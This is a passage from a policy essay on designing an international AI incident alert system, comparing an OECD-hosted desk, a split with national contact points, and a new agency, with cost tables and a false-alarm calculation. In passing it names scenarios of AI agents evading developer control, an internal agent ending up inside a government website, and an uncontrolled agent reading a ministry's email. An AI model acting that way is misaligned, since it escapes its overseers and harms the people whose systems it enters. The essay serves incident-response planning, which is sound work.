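Political pressure grew in the autumn of 2026. Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published on 21 September. They ask for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" but don't name an organisation to handle the reports. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November, six governments and ten companies agreed that results on incident reporting are urgently needed. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, they also pledged to share warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration, but the US government signed neither document.

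Governments that want to keep these promises could expand the OECD's tools, have the OECD study incidents while other bodies handle urgent alerts, or build a new system.

### Grow the tools into an alert service

The best reason to build on the OECD's work is that reaching agreement takes longer than building software. Governments have already spent years settling what an AI incident is, and the OECD Secretariat knows which officials in each government deal with AI. A new organisation would have to repeat much of that work. Adding a form for urgent reports and a staffed inbox to the existing system could be much quicker.

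Companies would also benefit from having one place to report. US cybersecurity reporting, by contrast, is split among 22 federal agencies with at least 45 requirements, some of which overlap, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim. Wei and Heim describe a simpler arrangement at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of everything from environmental damage to railway accidents and passes each one to the right agency. An OECD desk could do the same for AI. A company would report an incident once, and the desk would work out which governments needed to know.

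Two statements lend some support to building alerts on the OECD's work, though neither proposes an alert service. In February 2026, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now for frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes the OECD's format as designed to "inform real-time risk management".

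The Coast Guard's centre works because the agencies behind it have people to send. An OECD desk would depend on 38 or more governments having someone on duty at any hour to respond, and the Medicare case suggests that even a well-equipped government may not have anyone available.

### Let the OECD study incidents while others send alerts

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already splits the work this way. According to *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), each member state has a single point of contact, which forwards an incident notification to its counterparts in the other affected countries when the national response team or regulator asks. The contact point also sends the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a summary every three months with anonymised totals for incidents, threats and near misses.

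So one notification can lead to a detailed message sent quickly to the countries at risk and a later, anonymised one for analysts. The OECD could take ENISA's role for AI. National authorities would warn each other directly and, some weeks later, send the OECD an anonymised record in the OECD's format. The OECD would then learn about incidents that never reach the newspapers, which would make its data much better.

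*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, cites the OECD's common reporting framework as a reason to make national systems compatible, but argues that countries first need their own ability to detect and respond to incidents. Similarly, the IAEA's system for nuclear operating experience generally admits only countries that already have a national one. Building national systems first would also suit the OECD's framework, which was meant to supplement national reporting rules.

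Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to AI-related financial shocks and that the UN's digital technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. The OECD would hand over its definitions, format and archive to either body.

The OECD's analysts could also pass information back to the people who send alerts. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, point out that some harms only show up as a pattern. They recommend rules for spotting groups of smaller incidents that share a cause and happen within a set period. An analyst who noticed the same fault in records from four countries could report it, even if no single case had justified an alert.

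The weak point is handling AI incidents that don't involve an attacker. A cyber response team may reasonably decide that a failure caused by a badly tested update isn't its responsibility, and the consumer or water regulator may have nobody on duty over the weekend.

### Start afresh

A database compiled from news may lead officials to think that an incident starts on the day it is published. If they check it every week, they may also believe they have an early warning system and never pay for a real one. Companies would know the OECD as the organisation that publishes incidents, so an engineer with an unpatched weakness to report might not believe that this particular OECD inbox would keep the report confidential.

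A new body could avoid these habits from the start and include countries that had no part in the OECD's work. Six of the 20 countries behind the September call belong to neither the OECD nor GPAI: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. In the call, the 20 countries ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, also want an international AI agency, but for a different stated reason, which is that the technology is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states.

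The worry about companies' reporting habits is plausible but untested, because nobody can submit a report to the monitor yet. Building a new agency would also be slow, and an alert system is supposed to be ready before a crisis. Chatham House thinks rapid progress on global AI governance may have to wait until governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of inaction, perhaps because of a crisis.

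Dividing the work looks like the best way to start. The OECD could keep doing what it is good at, and the governments most interested in alerts wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. If the cyber teams proved poorly suited to handling AI failures, governments could still set up an OECD desk later.

### How far are the tools from an alert service?

Wei and Heim's November 2025 framework describes any incident reporting system by seven features, which makes it easier to measure how far the OECD's work is from an alert service. The first column of the table gives their options for each feature, and the last column sketches what an alert service would need.

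| Feature and options | AIM | OECD reporting format | Alert service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal: learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Learning | Mainly learning, though regulators could use it for accountability | Limiting harm that is under way |
| Who submits and who receives | Nobody submits; software collects news for the public | Anyone submits; no receiving office yet | Developers, operators and governments send to contact points |
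| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | All three | All three, with little detail on security | Mostly safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed: hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All stages, if reported in the press | All stages | Situations, near misses that could recur elsewhere, and harm in progress |
| Enforcement: voluntary or mandatory | Does not apply | Voluntary, unless a government requires it | Voluntary at first |
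| Reporter's identity: open, confidential or anonymous | Does not apply | Submitter gives affiliation and email | Confidential: recipients know it, the public doesn't |
| What happens next: sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Public disclosure | Left to each country | Sharing within hours, then action by the recipient |

The top row matters most because the goal of an alert service isn't among its options. Wei and Heim also say they do not discuss incidents that grow into emergencies or crises. Their advice is still useful for the reports that might set off an alert, but the alert itself needs a separate design.

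In the fourth row, "hazard" has a narrower meaning than the OECD gives it. Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a flaw in a system and "situation" for a flaw that the outside world is exposed to. In the invented TapWarden case, the faulty update was a hazard while it sat on the company's own computers and became a situation when the waterworks installed it. If an operator had caught the chlorine dose in time, that would have been a near miss. The OECD would probably call all three hazards. The best time for an alert is the situation stage, when sixty plants have the update and only one has had trouble.

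The alert system should not carry every near miss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI caused 12 serious harmful events a year (an invented number) and the same ratio held, there would be up to 3,600 near misses a year, or about ten a day. Most of these belong in a slower exchange between safety teams.

### A path in six steps

Governments can start before they choose a host for the alert system, because the early steps would help whichever body ends up sending the alerts. In their post on the OECD's blog, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé argue that policymakers who can't estimate an AI risk can still limit how far the harm would spread. A list of telephone numbers would be an inexpensive first step.

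| Step | Who decides | Cost | Main risk | New mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of contact points | Each government names an office | A little staff time | Numbers go out of date | No |
| Short urgent form | GPAI's members approve the text | Months of expert work | Vague rules on when to use it | No |
| Closed channel | The governments taking part | Software, security checks and a legal agreement | A leak | Not for a trial among volunteers |
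| Drills | Officials in each country | A few days a year | Governments hide poor results | No |
| Duty desk | GPAI or the OECD Council | Five or six salaries, plus support | False alarms, or delay at the desk | Yes |
| Binding instrument | The OECD Council | Probably years of negotiation | A weak text or a bad threshold | It is the mandate |

**Contact points.** Most governments would probably name their national cyber response team as the contact point. Many of these teams already belong to networks such as the worldwide FIRST or the Asia-Pacific APCERT. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, counts membership of such a network as a sign that a country can exchange risk information. EU countries could reuse their NIS2 contact points. The OECD would have to test each number by calling it periodically, preferably at night local time.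 Calling all 46 GPAI countries quarterly would take 184 calls a year. Frontier developers should have the list too, since it was a company that had to find the right inbox in Canberra.

**A short urgent form** would add the missing fields, such as urgency and instructions, and drop most of the others. Perset and colleagues allow for this, because they expect some situations to need extra guidelines, for example to get information from people with privileged access. GPAI could approve the form by written procedure, as it did the original.

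Deciding when to use the form is harder. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, arranged as a flowchart. The user first checks whether the incident is in scope and whether it is on a short list of threats that are reported straight to other governments. The list could include theft of a dangerous model's weights, expert-level help with a biological weapon, or an AI system that has evaded its frontier developer's control. If the incident isn't on the list, the user considers how severe the harm is, then whether it could cross borders, and finally whether it could become irreversible. The three possible outcomes are "escalation", which mobilises governments internationally; "alert", which in their scheme means giving other countries information or support; and no action.

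TapWarden would not be on the immediate list, because its maker isn't a frontier developer, and the harm on Friday night was still small. But the same update was running in three countries and could have poisoned people, so the later questions would probably have led to at least an alert. The Medicare breach might have qualified immediately, depending on whether an internal agent that ends up inside a government website has "evaded" control.

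Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented incidents and variations on them. They found that rules requiring confirmed harm tend to miss the most serious cases, since a developer that knows its model was stolen can't see what the thief does with it. They also warn that legal wording is hard to apply under time pressure. Vague wording also caused problems in the American car industry. When it was unclear which documents about defects manufacturers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the same problem investigators had identified, according to Wei and Heim.

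A few willing governments could try a closed channel for sharing information about incidents without a decision by the whole OECD. Singapore's proposed pilot also allows for smaller groups of interested countries, according to EconoTimes. Participants would need to agree on who may read a message, who may pass it on, and whether a regulator may use it against the sender, which is harder than building the software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks sharing information about incidents second in importance among its priorities but sixth in cost-effectiveness.

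The channel also needs a fallback. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by someone who has worked in humanitarian emergencies, raises the question of who would keep governments in touch if their normal lines were compromised. An uncontrolled AI agent in a ministry's network might be reading the ministry's email, so there should be a paper copy of the contact list.

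The organisers should run the first drill before the closed channel is set up, using ordinary telephones and a harmless invented case. A useful measure is how long it takes for someone who can act on the message to read it. The Medicare email would have done badly on this measure. Governments may not want others to see their results, so the organisers could show each country only its own time and the group's average.

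A duty desk of six people, each paid an assumed €120,000 a year, would cost €720,000 in salaries. Shared among GPAI's 46 countries, that is about €15,700 each, on top of the present €20,000 fee. This is a small sum for a national government but a large increase for GPAI. Giving the desk enough authority would be harder than funding it, because someone there would have to be allowed to send a warning that embarrasses a member without asking that member first. Governments should copy the desk on alerts they send each other, but should not need its approval, which could delay them.

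A binding OECD Council Decision could require members to keep their contact points staffed and to answer urgent questions within a set time. A duty to warn others might follow once governments trusted the system. Countries outside the OECD, such as Singapore, would have to accept the rules separately. Chatham House suggests drafting crisis frameworks in advance and leaving the hardest questions, including enforcement and funding, until governments are ready to approve the frameworks. A finished draft would be useful if a crisis suddenly made governments willing to sign, but one written before any drills would contain a lot of guesses.

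### Would governments share what they keep secret?

Governments often would not share alerts about their own affairs. A military whose AI agent has got into a foreign network won't announce this through the OECD, and an intelligence agency may prefer to exploit a weakness it has found rather than report it. Chatham House describes the United States and China as putting national advantage before cooperation, and better software won't change those priorities.

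But some warnings can only come from governments. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a propaganda campaign linked to Russian military intelligence. Intelligence officers, journalists and media analysts detected it, but it produced no signal in any AI developer's systems. If companies alone could send alerts, the channel would miss cases like this.

A government can sometimes help others respond to a threat without revealing how it learned of it. For example, it could tell hospitals to block five network addresses tonight without saying that it had been listening to the attackers. The hospitals would have to act partly on trust, and the advice might still reveal something to a clever adversary. Even so, such advice is probably the most that governments will offer at first. Most early alerts would concern accidents at companies, where the home government has less to hide.

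Some countries will receive warnings and send none. That may be tolerable for a while, since sharing a warning with one more country doesn't make it less useful to the others, though it does raise the risk of leaks. It would be worse if the United States were the main sender and decided it was getting nothing back.

### Can a public database and a confidential channel share a host?

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each goal. Publicity and secrecy conflict at least as much as learning and accountability do.

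One organisation can run both the public monitor and an alert desk if the two are really kept separate. The OECD's tax work shows that it can arrange for governments to exchange files that its own staff can't read. But staff at an alert desk would have to read the alerts to be useful, so they would know things that their colleagues at the public monitor did not.

Suppose a newspaper reports a chlorine scare at one Estonian waterworks, and the monitor records it as a local incident. The OECD's alert staff know confidentially that sixty plants are at risk. Correcting the record would leak the secret, but leaving it alone would mean publishing something the staff know to be misleading, which might reassure a waterworks manager in Sweden.

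The least bad option is probably to leave the public database as it is and run the alert channel separately, with its own team, managers, servers and web address. The monitor already carries a warning that the OECD doesn't verify its contents. Nothing should pass automatically from the alert channel to the database. Once the danger has passed, the sender could release an account of the incident, or the OECD could publish anonymised totals like the quarterly ones under NIS2.

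Even then, companies might not take part. NASA also runs a version of its pilots' reporting system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some of them quit because they thought it was ineffective. It helps if the host has no power to punish, but people also have to see that their reports lead to action.

### Who checks a report?

Perhaps nobody can check in the first hour whether a report is true. The recipient can more realistically check who sent it, which the closed channel's login would mostly establish, and ask how sure the sender is. The recipient could then start with precautions that are easy to reverse.

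A developer's home government is usually best placed to ask the company for logs, but it may also want to protect the company, so it shouldn't have the final say. Nobody has shown that the OECD has engineers who could judge at any hour whether an agent has escaped. The Paris declaration mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government institutes compare their methods for testing AI. Those institutes could try to reproduce a fault within days, but they would need access to the model, and the declaration gives them no emergency role.

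Wei and Heim suggest that a phased duty to report, in which the first notice can be incomplete, as under the AI Act, may suit severe AI incidents. Recipients of alerts based on these first notices should expect some details to be wrong.

A second source of reports helps even when it is incomplete. In the US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, reports by air traffic staff make up 7% of the records and add information to another 7% that someone else had already reported. Similarly, businesses and public bodies that use AI could fill gaps in developers' accounts of failures, which is one reason to follow Singapore's proposal and take reports from both groups.

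### What do false alarms do to trust?

Alerts taken straight from the news would nearly all be false, as the earlier calculation showed, but even reports from engineers will sometimes be wrong. How much this matters depends on what the alert asks people to do. Acting on one is worthwhile if

*p × L > C*,

where *p* is the probability that the alert is true, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting.

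Consider two examples with invented figures. A waterworks could prevent €1 million of damage by spending €2,000 on overtime to put its pumps under local control for a night, so acting makes sense if the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being true. For a hospital that would lose €500,000 by disconnecting its systems to prevent €2 million of damage, the chance must be above 25%. Governments should therefore use early, uncertain alerts to request cheap precautions, and should usually wait for better evidence before asking anyone to shut something down.

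Past errors also change *p*. If nine out of ten previous alerts were false, a sensible duty officer will start by giving a new one about a 10% chance of being true. The officer may then ignore a message the sender has marked "likely", and the hospital would do nothing even if the sender was right. Quick cancellations would limit the harm from each mistake but wouldn't restore the officer's confidence.

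Tracking the accuracy of alerts is difficult, though, because a successful alert can look like a false one. If every Swedish waterworks switched its pumps in time, nobody would be poisoned, and the managers might think they had worked on a Friday night for nothing. The people running the system would have to call them the following week to ask whether they had found the faulty update.
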